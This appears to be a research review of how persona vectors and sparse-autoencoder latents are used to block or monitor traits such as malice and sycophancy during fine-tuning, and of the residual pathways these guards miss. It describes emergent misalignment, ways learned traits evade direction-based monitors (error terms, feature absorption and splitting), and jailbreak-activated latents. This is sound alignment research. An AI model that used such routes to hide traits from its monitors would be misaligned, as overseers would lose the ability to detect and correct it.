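# Residual trait pathways: what persona vectors and sparse-autoencoder features miss during fine-tuning

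## Trait directions, training-time interventions and residual pathways

Language models pick up habits from their training data. A company that fine-tunes a general chat model on its own support transcripts may get a model that knows the company's products but also flatters every customer. Researchers call such a tendency a trait when it appears across many prompts. The usual examples are malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). A trait often corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. Developers who have found that direction can act on it during fine-tuning, hoping the model will learn the task without the trait.

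The protection is often partial, and it matters how the model acquired the rest of the trait. Training may have pushed the model along the guarded direction, in which case a stronger guard would have been enough. Or it may have produced the same behaviour through a residual pathway, which is some other part of the model's activity outside the guarded direction. A stronger guard on the original direction then does little, and a monitor that reads only that direction misses the change.

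### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result. The vector's value at one layer and one token is called an activation, written h. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model with 48 layers, h has 5,120 entries (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

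A direction is a vector v of length one in the same space. The projection of h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩, is a number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction. If v represents sycophancy, a high projection should accompany flattering answers, and adding a multiple of v to h while the model writes should make its answers more flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the idea to Word2vec, a system that predates chat models and represents words as vectors. In Word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

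Researchers find trait directions in two main ways. The first uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Lambert describes the method, a persona vector is the mean activation on responses that show the trait minus the mean on responses that show its opposite. The second uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rebuilds activations from a few active units. Each unit, or latent, has its own direction, and researchers search for the latents that control the trait.

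### Fine-tuning and the main test case

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, here mostly pairs of prompts and answers. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) needs fewer resources because the developer freezes each large weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. The inner dimension these two matrices share is the rank, which limits the number of independent directions in which the correction can act. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses rank 64 on a model with 7 billion parameters, and *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses rank 16 on one with 8 billion. Most of the evidence on residual pathways comes from runs of about this size.

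Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code. The broad effect largely disappeared when the same kind of code was presented as material for a security course. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced emergent misalignment with wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, and in models that had never had safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse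 a direct harmful request, so the effect is different from a simple loss of refusals. Training a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it. The reason such narrow data has such broad effects is still disputed, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

Reliance on small adapters limits what one can conclude, because findings about the pathways a rank-16 adapter uses may not hold for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning. The adapters produced 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning 0.3%. The adapters also moved the activations toward the misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. Full fine-tuning did produce broad misalignment when the training data was openly harmful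 medical advice, so the effect of the training method depends on the data.

### How researchers score a trait

Nearly every number in this field comes from a judge, a second language model that scores answers against a rubric. Persona-vector work usually uses a trait score from 0 to 100. Grant and colleagues, for instance, ask the model 20 open-ended questions, sample 10 answers to each, and report the mean score.

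Work on emergent misalignment more often reports the rate of misaligned answers. The judge scores each answer for alignment and coherence, again from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish.

These rates depend on the questions, the judge, the threshold and the denominator, so two rates are comparable only if all four match. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of samples were misaligned on the eight questions they selected, but only 6% on their longer list of 48. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the published recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, 6.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned, or 4.8% of all answers. Nadaf noticed that his judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score.

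### What a residual pathway is, exactly

Suppose that an intervention acts at one layer on one or more directions. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the space those directions span; for a single direction v, Ph is just ⟨h, v⟩v. With I as the identity matrix, every activation then splits exactly into two parts:

h = Ph + (I − P)h

If h = (3, 4, 12) and the targeted direction is the first axis, then Ph = (3, 0, 0) and (I − P)h = (0, 4, 12). The intervention acts on Ph.

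When the base model and the fine-tuned model receive the same text, their outputs may differ because fine-tuning changed Ph, (I − P)h, or the weights of the later layers that turn both into words. A hybrid run would help separate these changes. It would use the fine-tuned model throughout but, at the layer in question, replace its Ph at every token with the base model's Ph. If the hybrid still showed more of the trait than the base model, that remaining increase would have come through a residual pathway.

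The definition covers two cases. Other directions at the same layer may carry the trait, or later layers whose weights have changed may produce it from an activation that looks ordinary at the layer of the intervention. A later layer would also count if it wrote v back into the stream, because a targeted direction is specific to a particular place in the model.

The vector splits cleanly into two parts, but the behaviour may not, because later layers are non-linear. One route can compensate for another, so the shares of a trait that the two parts carry don't have to add up to 100%. SAE latents fit this picture only roughly, because a latent's activation comes from a learned encoder with a cut-off. Keeping a latent inactive is therefore close to holding Ph fixed, but it isn't the same operation.

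These interventions leave plenty of room for other routes. Intervening on one direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct leaves 5,119 dimensions free, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu constrain 20 of about 131,000 latents, at one of 32 layers. These counts alone are weak evidence that fine-tuning uses other routes, since a model might use only a handful of dimensions for a given trait, and that number has to be measured.

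### Adding, ablating and penalising

Adding a direction v means replacing the activation h with h + εv during fine-tuning, but not afterwards. Ablating a direction means removing the targeted component from the activation, so that later layers receive (I − P)h. Penalising a direction means adding a term to the training loss that grows as the targeted latents move from their base-model values toward the trait, without editing the activation directly.

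Preventative steering is counterintuitive because the developer adds the vector for a trait that the model should not learn. The usual reasoning, as Lambert gives it, is that the model then doesn't need to shift along that direction to fit the data. Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), is the best-known training method based on ablation. Drake and Eberstadt describe it as projecting out directions during fine-tuning and then testing the model without the projection. Latent blocking, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, penalises chosen SAE latents.

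The operations leave the target in different states. Ablation sets Ph to zero, but only where and while it is applied. A penalty discourages movement relative to the base model but does not prevent it. Under addition, the optimiser can still move the model's own activations along v in either direction, so their final position has to be measured.

### The remaining share

To compare protections across models and traits, one needs a measure of how much of the trait got through. The remaining share is the rise in the trait after protected training divided by the rise after unprotected training:

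remaining share = (protected − base) / (unprotected − base)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 30 on sycophancy before fine-tuning, 90 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 45 after fine-tuning with protection. The remaining share is (45 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 15/60, or 25%. Dividing 45 by 90 would give 50%, twice the correct share, and understate the protection, because 30 of those 45 points were there before training.

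Chat models can show sycophancy and hallucination before they are fine-tuned on trait data. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) measured both traits in three chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The original models scored between 4% and 34%, and fine-tuning on trait data raised the scores to between 89% and 100%.

A share below zero means the protected model ended up with less of the trait than the base model had, and a share above 100% means it ended up with more than ordinary fine-tuning produced. If ordinary fine-tuning barely raises the trait, the denominator is close to zero and the share is mostly noise. Nadaf sensibly reports a share only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero.

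The remaining share of the damage also depends on the scale used to measure it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and cut mean alignment from 98.7 to 45.2. Steering the finished model toward honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% and raised the mean to 60.9, which left 59% of the damage as measured by the rate and 71% as measured by the mean. These aren't strictly remaining shares, because the steering came after training, but they are calculated the same way. With a cut-off at 30, an answer that moves from 25 to 35 no longer counts towards the rate, even though it is still a bad answer.

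The remaining share also doesn't measure how much the protection interferes with intended learning. A fine-tune that taught the model nothing would get the best possible score, zero. Grant and colleagues checked for this by using malicious training answers written entirely in capital letters, with the capitals standing for something harmless that the model should learn. Undefended training gave 99.4% capitals, while preventative steering at ε = 2 gave 50.8%, so the steering blocked a good part of the harmless lesson along with the malice.

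### A weak dose or another route

If the remaining share is 40%, there are at least two possible explanations, and the share alone can't distinguish them. The intervention may have been too weak, so that the model still learned the trait through the targeted direction. Or the intervention may have blocked that direction, and the model learned the trait by another route.

How much of the trait remains depends on the strength of the steering. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on strongly malicious data, the trait score was 91.7 without protection, 63.3 with preventative steering at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. It would therefore be a serious mistake to attribute all of the score remaining at ε = 1 to hidden pathways. But the 2.8 doesn't show that there are no other routes. From about ε = 3 upward, the steering also stopped the model from learning the capitals,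 and steering strong enough to block unrelated learning may be blocking every route to the trait at once.

Measuring the targeted direction as well as the trait can separate the two explanations. If the direction has moved along with the trait, the intervention was at least partly too weak. If the direction stays suppressed while the behaviour returns, the behaviour is coming through another pathway. Both can be true of the same model, in which case one can strengthen the intervention until the direction stops moving, then measure how much of the trait remains.

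Ustaomeroglu and Qu report the clearest case of a trait returning while its target stayed suppressed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice under latent blocking and continued past their usual single epoch (one pass through the data). After two epochs, one such model gave about 32% misaligned answers, against 0% for the base model. The blocking penalty stayed near zero throughout the extended training, which suggests that the penalised latents had not become active again. However, the penalty is averaged over the training answers, which are all financial advice, while the misalignment appears on other questions, where the latents could in principle be active. A stricter check would measure the latents' activation on the answers in which the trait appears.

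The same gap weakens similar evidence in the preventative-steering data. At ε = 2, the protected model's activations projected 7.0 units less onto the malice vector than the base model's did, yet the model scored 33.3 for malice. This suggests that the trait remained even though its projection onto the vector was suppressed, but both numbers are averages. A model that gave mostly mild answers and some vicious ones could produce the same averages, even if the vicious answers still had high projections onto the vector.

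Nadaf projected a small misalignment subspace out of an already misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while it generated answers, which removed 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). He writes that the rest might reflect other routes or a weaker operation, and that he cannot tell which from his measurement. A projection sets its target exactly to zero, but it can still be weak if it acts at only some of the layers, because the layers in between can write the component back.

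## What contrastive extraction captures and what it leaves out

Whether a guard on a persona vector covers a trait depends first on how researchers computed the vector. Several steps in that short computation affect which forms of the trait the vector captures.

### From a trait description to a vector

The procedure that Chen and colleagues introduced, as later papers describe it, begins with a written description of the trait. A language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts (the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation), with one prompt to elicit the trait and the other to elicit its opposite. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapts the prompts for models that cannot yet follow instructions. For malice, one text describes a man who calculates every action to make others suffer, and its counterpart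 describes a principled man who likes to help.

The model then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. The questions are harmless, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original procedure used five prompt pairs and 20 questions, which gives 200 answers per trait.

A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only answers that pass on both. Without this filter, the trait set would include answers in which the model ignored its instructions. For each remaining answer, they average the activations over all response tokens. They then average over the answers in each set and subtract the anti-trait mean from the trait mean, separately at each layer.

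Averaging over tokens favours traits that appear throughout an answer. If only 20 of an answer's 200 tokens contain the harmful suggestion, they make up a tenth of the average. Some researchers instead read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to write. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, compared the two and found that response averages make better steering vectors.

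The subtraction gives one vector per layer, and the developer usually has to pick one. Chen and colleagues tested every fourth layer, as Izawa and colleagues report, and chose layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for most traits but layer 16 for hallucination. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through the model. Robertson and colleagues argue that a fixed layer can make a sound direction look weak, because the best layer varies by trait. They measured how well the individual trait-minus-opposite differences agree in direction at the last prompt token, and searched only the layers with high agreement. Across three model families, this cut the number of trials needed to get within 95% of the best result by 39.8% on average.

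### What the average keeps

Subtraction cancels what the two sets of answers share, such as their topics, but keeps any average difference between them, including differences unrelated to the trait. If malicious answers tend to be shorter than kind ones, the vector partly encodes shortness. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) limits this problem by using 200 pairs of sentences for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and syntax. The drawback is that the model only reads these sentences, whereas a persona vector comes from answers the model wrote itself.

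The vector also depends on the choice of opposite. If n is the mean activation on ordinary answers, the vector is (trait mean − n) − (anti-trait mean − n). The second term measures how far the anti-trait prompt pushed the model towards conspicuous kindness, which may not be the reverse of how the model becomes malicious.

A more serious limitation appears when a trait has several forms. Suppose a model can be malicious through open cruelty or through quiet manipulation, and that these move the activation along two orthogonal directions of length one, u1 and u2. Suppose also that 80% of the trait answers are cruel, 20% are manipulative, and the anti-trait answers are neither. Then

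v = 0.8u1 + 0.2u2

The length of v is √(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.82, so its cosine is 0.8/0.82 ≈ 0.97 with u1 and 0.2/0.82 ≈ 0.24 with u2. Removing a direction from a unit vector reduces its squared length by the square of their cosine. Removing v therefore eliminates about 94% of the squared length of u1 but only about 6% of that of u2, the manipulative mode. A developer who tested v by steering would see malice rise and fall convincingly, but mostly as cruelty.

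Better-balanced prompts do not solve this. If the prompts are split evenly between the two modes, removing v takes away half of each mode's squared length. With k equally common orthogonal modes, it takes away 1/k, so each of ten modes would keep 90%. Covering a trait that occupies several dimensions requires several vectors.

A mode that the prompts never elicit contributes nothing to v, and if it is orthogonal to the other modes, removing v does not affect it. The prompts could easily miss a trait that the model shows only when certain cues are present.

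### How mixed real traits are

Real modes needn't be orthogonal, so the damage depends on the angles between them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured this by extracting three vectors for malice from the open model OLMo-3-7B, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All the pairwise cosines were below 0.5, so removing any one of these vectors would leave more than three quarters of the squared length of either of the others.

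All three vectors made the model more malicious, but the motives differed somewhat. The researchers sorted the steered answers by motive, using a psychologist's four categories. Malice as a means to an end was the most common motive with all three vectors. The description vector produced more retaliation for a wounded ego, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and almost no sadism.

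Some of the distance between these vectors may be sampling noise, since 72% of the description pairs passed the judge's filter but only 14% of the dialogue pairs did. For each of the four traits, the vectors obtained with two different judge models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. The form of the extraction prompts seems to matter much more than the choice of judge.

Directions can also change from question to question. Robertson and colleagues extracted vectors with five prompt pairs and 100 questions per concept. For some concepts, the prompt pairs agreed on a direction within each question, but that direction rotated between questions. Concepts with more rotation took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and reached a lower best steering score (−0.46). These correlations are moderate, each accounting for about a fifth of the variation. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found several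 clusters of preferred steering directions for corrigibility, a model's readiness to accept correction. A single shared direction would have produced one cluster, but the paper's non-linear steering method may account for some of the clustering.

Robertson and colleagues think that researchers give up on single directions too early, and that a useful one often exists but is hard to find. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that steering doesn't work. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to block a trait, because even when a direction produces the trait well, there can be other ways to produce it.

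### Small components with large effects

The percentages above measure squared length, which is a poor guide to behaviour. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in a steering vector. They defined a loss that is low when the model begins its answer with a chosen word, such as "I" for a refusal ("I can't help with that"), and estimated the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector. The matrix's leading eigenvectors, called sharp directions, are those along which the loss curves most.

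Researchers removed the 15 sharpest directions from ordinary contrastive vectors in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These directions made up only 1 to 5% of each vector's squared length, which is still more than the 0.4% or so expected by chance for 15 directions out of roughly 4,000. Most cleaned vectors had a cosine above 0.974 with the originals, so by the usual measures they had barely changed.

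Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 78% of harmful requests. Steering with a contrastive vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered the rate to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. The cleaned vectors did better than the originals in all 25 comparisons of generated text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 2.6% of the vector's squared length shrank the gap between the steered and unsteered word probabilities by a factor of three to four.

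Azizi and colleagues also report that steering along the sharp part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions. This result is weaker than it sounds, because reversal rates ranged from 53% to 100% of inputs and random vectors scored between 60% and 86% in most conditions. Azizi and colleagues attribute the harm to surface features, such as wording and response format, which the sharp directions capture. Removing those directions helps whether or not that explanation is correct.

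These vectors came from 20 contrastive pairs, and the researchers defined sharpness by the first word of an answer. Persona vectors, which average over whole answers, may contain more or less of this component. Still, the result undermines any inference from geometry alone, so one has to measure the behaviour. If 3% of a vector can dominate its effect, then a guard that removes 94% of a mode's squared length may leave behind a part that affects behaviour, and the 94% of u2 that survives in the worked example may do very little.

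### Style and substance

Persona vectors may also capture the tone of a malicious answer but not its advice. If so, a model could learn to give harmful advice politely without moving far along the malice vector.

Izawa and colleagues' results seem at first to support this. They extracted vectors for six traits (malice, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both from the residual stream and from the separate outputs that each layer adds to it. The trait direction changed abruptly at one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen (19 for hallucination) and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed stable.

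Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, which carry information between tokens. The researchers scored each head by how much it contributed to the layer's trait vector. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits, and the researchers named them style modulation heads.

When Qwen was prompted to show a trait, setting the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero, first at layer 20 and then at layers 15 and 19, sharply lowered its trait scores. Zeroing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed about the same.

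Steering through the three heads also worked better than steering the residual stream. The heads were the best place to steer in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. For humour in Qwen, steering with coherence kept at 80 or above could reach an average trait score of 60.7 through the heads, compared with 17.8 at the usual place in the residual stream.

These experiments don't fully support the name "style modulation". The same heads drive hallucination, which involves inventing facts, not just changing tone. A stable MMLU score shows that the model can still recall facts without the heads, but it is little evidence of whether they affect the advice the model gives. Izawa and colleagues conclude from the side effects of amplifying the harmful traits that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts". They also found such heads spread over several layers in two larger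 models, gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the concentration in one layer may not hold in larger models.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues come closer to separating tone from conduct because they extracted vectors for both rudeness and malice. They tested the vectors on OLMo-3 after each stage of post-training. After the model was trained on polite demonstrations, the rudeness vector had less effect but the malice vector had more. The malice vector weakened only after preference training, which included signals against harmful content. If the malice vector had captured little more than rudeness, both should have weakened together. But the two vectors evolved in parallel during pretraining, so they probably overlap.

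*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) audited 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-8B, steering increased hyperbole and rudeness most. The nine agentic traits, which describe conduct such as being ethical, collaborative or goal-oriented, rose by an average of only 3.8 points, against 21.4 for the 19 generic traits. However, both models already scored at least 70 out of 100 on all nine agentic traits, which left little room for an increase, and hallucination was also among the five traits that moved most. The results therefore don't show that steering works on style and not on conduct.

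Researchers could test directly whether the malice vector tracks tone or harm by collecting polite and rude answers, half of each harmful and half harmless, and comparing their projections onto the vector. None of these studies ran that test. Their results suggest that persona vectors capture a good deal of style and some substance, in unknown proportions.

### Traits a model refuses to show

Contrastive extraction needs examples of the trait, which a well-trained model may refuse to produce. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b would not write malicious answers when its system prompt contained the word "evil". This left the trait set empty, so the contrast could not be computed.

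The researchers then used a public fine-tuned variant of the same model with weaker safeguards. Its answers scored 55.6 on average under the malicious prompts and 3.8 under the opposite prompts, so the usual subtraction worked. When they added the resulting vector to the activations of the original gpt-oss-20b, its malice score reached 61.6 at the best combination of layer and strength. The standard deviation was 44 on a scale from 0 to 100, which means that many answers were near one extreme or the other. When the original model still refused, it did so partway through its written reasoning, after recognizing where that reasoning was leading.

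The transfer suggests that the original model already had some internal means of producing malice that the standard procedure couldn't find. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence. They did not compare their vector with a random one of equal length, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers. But the vector is less likely to merely encode the variant's missing safeguards, because both sets of answers came from the variant, so any constant difference between the two models cancels in the subtraction.

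This failure is a problem for anyone planning to protect a model during fine-tuning, because the safer the starting model, the harder it is to collect the answers that show the trait, which are needed to extract a vector. A vector from a less safe related model could substitute, but fine-tuning the original model may not bring out the trait along the same direction.

### The case for persona vectors

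The best argument for persona vectors is that they work, even in models quite different from the one that produced them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour lagged far behind malice. Vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The pattern largely held in Apertus-8B from its earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, but malice vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

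If trait directions form this early and persist, then fine-tuning on bad data may mostly strengthen an existing direction. Guarding that direction would then cover much of what the model could learn.

The vectors also still work when researchers change the prompts used to extract them. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for Llama-3-8B stay effective when a different language model, even a small open one, writes the contrastive prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared seven types of prompt on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the resulting vectors performed about equally well.

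Braun's seven types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in distinctly different directions. Vectors also change direction during pretraining. The earliest OLMo vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so removing an early vector's direction from the final vector would leave about 91% of its squared length. Yet adding the early vector still brings out the trait. Steering evidently tolerates large errors in direction, so successful steering cannot show that a vector captures the whole trait.

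*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compares mean-difference vectors with vectors that follow the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but almost all the pairs had statistically equivalent effects on behaviour. In the most extreme case, two vectors for sentiment pointed more than 120 degrees apart. That case calls for caution, because two vectors that both do very little would also count as equivalent.

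Protection depends mostly on how closely a persona vector matches the change that fine-tuning makes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares the two using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns from the activations of two models at once, here a model before and after narrow fine-tuning. Steering with the crosscoder's main latent for emergent misalignment brought out several kinds of bad behaviour. That latent had a cosine of 0.171 with a persona vector for toxicity and 0.175 with one for refusal. These were the highest values of any latent and far above chance, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine below 0.02. But removing either persona vector would take away only about 3% of the latent's squared length. The paper suggests that the latent represents a broader persona than either vector does. It also cites earlier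 work in which the cosines came close to 0.4, which would still leave about 84% of the squared length after removal.

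## What sparse-autoencoder features capture and what they leave out

Extracting a persona vector requires naming a trait first, whereas an SAE learns a long list of latents from ordinary text without being given any traits. Researchers then search the list for latents that control a trait such as malice or flattery, and they may find some that nobody would have thought to write a prompt for. The results depend on what the SAE learned and how researchers search.

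### The decomposition and its error term

An SAE's encoder reads an activation h and computes a number z_k for each latent k, which is zero for nearly all of them. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction d_k by z_k and adds the results to a constant vector b. Training brings this sum close to h but never makes it exact, so the full equation has an error term e:

h = b + Σ z_k d_k + e

The SAE that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents, but at most 64 can be active at any one token. The error term e is the part of the activation that those 64 latents and the constant don't reconstruct.

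A latent-based intervention changes some of the z_k and leaves e as it was. To switch a latent off, researchers usually subtract z_k d_k from h and pass on the rest, error included, because feeding the model the rebuilt activation alone would degrade it. In latent blocking, Ustaomeroglu and Qu make no direct use of how well their SAE rebuilds the activation. If fine-tuning puts part of a trait into e, no latent registers the change. The error term is therefore a residual pathway that would stay open even if a developer held all 2.1 million latents fixed. (Projecting d_k out of the whole activation would also remove whatever part of e lies along d_k, but that is directional ablation, which doesn't depend on z_k.)

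### How much the error term holds

Researchers usually measure an SAE's quality by explained variance, which *Aligned Training* (2026) defines as one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared distance of the activations from their mean. Published values are often very high, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows why they can mislead. Many language models produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector at certain tokens. These values are often similar regardless of the text's content. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they cause a single direction to account for 99.9% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs that direction well gets a nearly perfect score.

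Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they compared, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. These figures are more relevant than the total because a trait presumably shows in the part of the activation that changes with the content. They probably overstate the problem for the best SAEs, because Delisle and Tan trained small ones on 5 million tokens. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was only about 2.1 times the unexplained share of the total variance.

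Variance is a poor guide to behaviour, so researchers also replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. If the model's loss is 3.0 with its own activations, 3.1 with the reconstructions and 10 with the activations set to zero, the SAE has recovered 6.9 of the 7 points of loss added by zeroing, or about 99%. But this score is an average over ordinary text, very little of which is malicious, so an SAE could lose much of what makes a model malicious and still score well.

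*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a far larger effect on output when error terms are left out. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. With error terms included, the predictions differed from the original model's by a mean KL divergence of 0.0014, where zero means identical predictions. Without them, the divergence was 46.96, so the two sets of predictions had little in common. The test used only 10 samples, and graphs of this kind usually replace many layers at once, so the errors compound. An SAE at a single layer should change the predictions much less.

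*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) reports that a model can recover safety-related behaviour suppressed through refusal latents, mainly through the error term, while those latents stay near their imposed values. Cui, Shen and Yang searched for such a route deliberately, so their result shows that one exists, but not whether fine-tuning would find it.

Engels and colleagues found that much of an SAE's reconstruction error can be predicted linearly from the activation, which suggests that the error contains ordinary features the SAE could have learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this with Gemma-2-9B and clinical text. General-purpose SAEs left more linear structure in their error than SAEs trained on clinical text, which had used their latents for that domain.

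SAEs are most likely to miss rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic activations, for which the true features are known. When the features had realistically uneven frequencies, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three between 7% and 9%. The features they recovered were mostly the frequent ones. A trait that seldom appears in an SAE's training text may therefore have no latent.

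### Splitting and absorption

An SAE may also represent a trait without having a single latent that reliably tracks it. In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one latent with several more selective ones. A sarcasm latent, for example, might split into latents for sarcastic advice, sarcastic reviews and sarcastic dialogue. Blocking one of these does not block the others.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists but has gaps. In an example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), India implies Asia, so the SAE may learn one latent for India and another for "Asia, except India".

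*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a proof by Chanin and colleagues that sparsity encourages an SAE's latent for a specific feature to absorb a more general one. To apply the argument to a trait, suppose malicious text on most subjects produces the activation w1 and malicious financial advice produces w1 + w2, where w1 and w2 are orthogonal unit vectors. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents at strength 1 to reconstruct the financial case, for a total of 2. If the second latent instead points along (w1 + w2)/√2, it can reconstruct the same activation by itself at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so a penalty on total activity favours the second arrangement.

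The malice latent is then inactive on malicious financial advice, so switching it off or penalising it there has no effect, even though half the squared length of the other latent's direction lies along w1. Absorption can also be partial. *C2R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as degrees of one effect, in which a second latent takes over some or all of a feature. The original latent would then understate the trait on some texts without missing it completely.

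Researchers usually measure both effects with a spelling task that Chanin and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it, they find the latents that best detect a word's first letter. They count splitting when an extra latent raises F1, a standard accuracy score, by more than 0.03. For absorption, they look for words on which the main latents fail. A later version by Karvonen and colleagues counts these failures only if a linear classifier still identifies the letter and another latent, aligned with the classifier's direction, is active in place of the main ones.

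*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, and the rates rise with the number of latents and with sparsity. This trend is discouraging for anyone using an SAE with 2.1 million latents and 64 active at a time. However, the rates were measured on first letters, a much simpler concept than malice, so they may not carry over to traits.

Splitting also makes trait latents harder to find. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared latents with the directions of linear classifiers for the same concepts. Most of the latents similar to those directions ranked high, but several that could steer the model well ranked low because they were less active, so any cut-off by rank would exclude them.

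### How OpenAI chose ten latents

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o into nine misaligned versions, eight using obviously wrong advice in different domains and one using insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment and computed the change in each latent's average activation. They ranked all 2.1 million latents by their increase, averaged over the nine models, and kept the top 1,000. Each latent's number is its place in this ranking.

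They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents, adding the latent's direction to the model's activations at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect on misalignment. Subtracting these latents' directions from the misaligned models' activations also reduced misalignment.

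The strongest was latent #10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation separated such prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain.

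The other nine latents are less obviously about malice:

- Sarcastic advice (#89), sarcasm and satire (#31), and sarcasm in fiction (#55).
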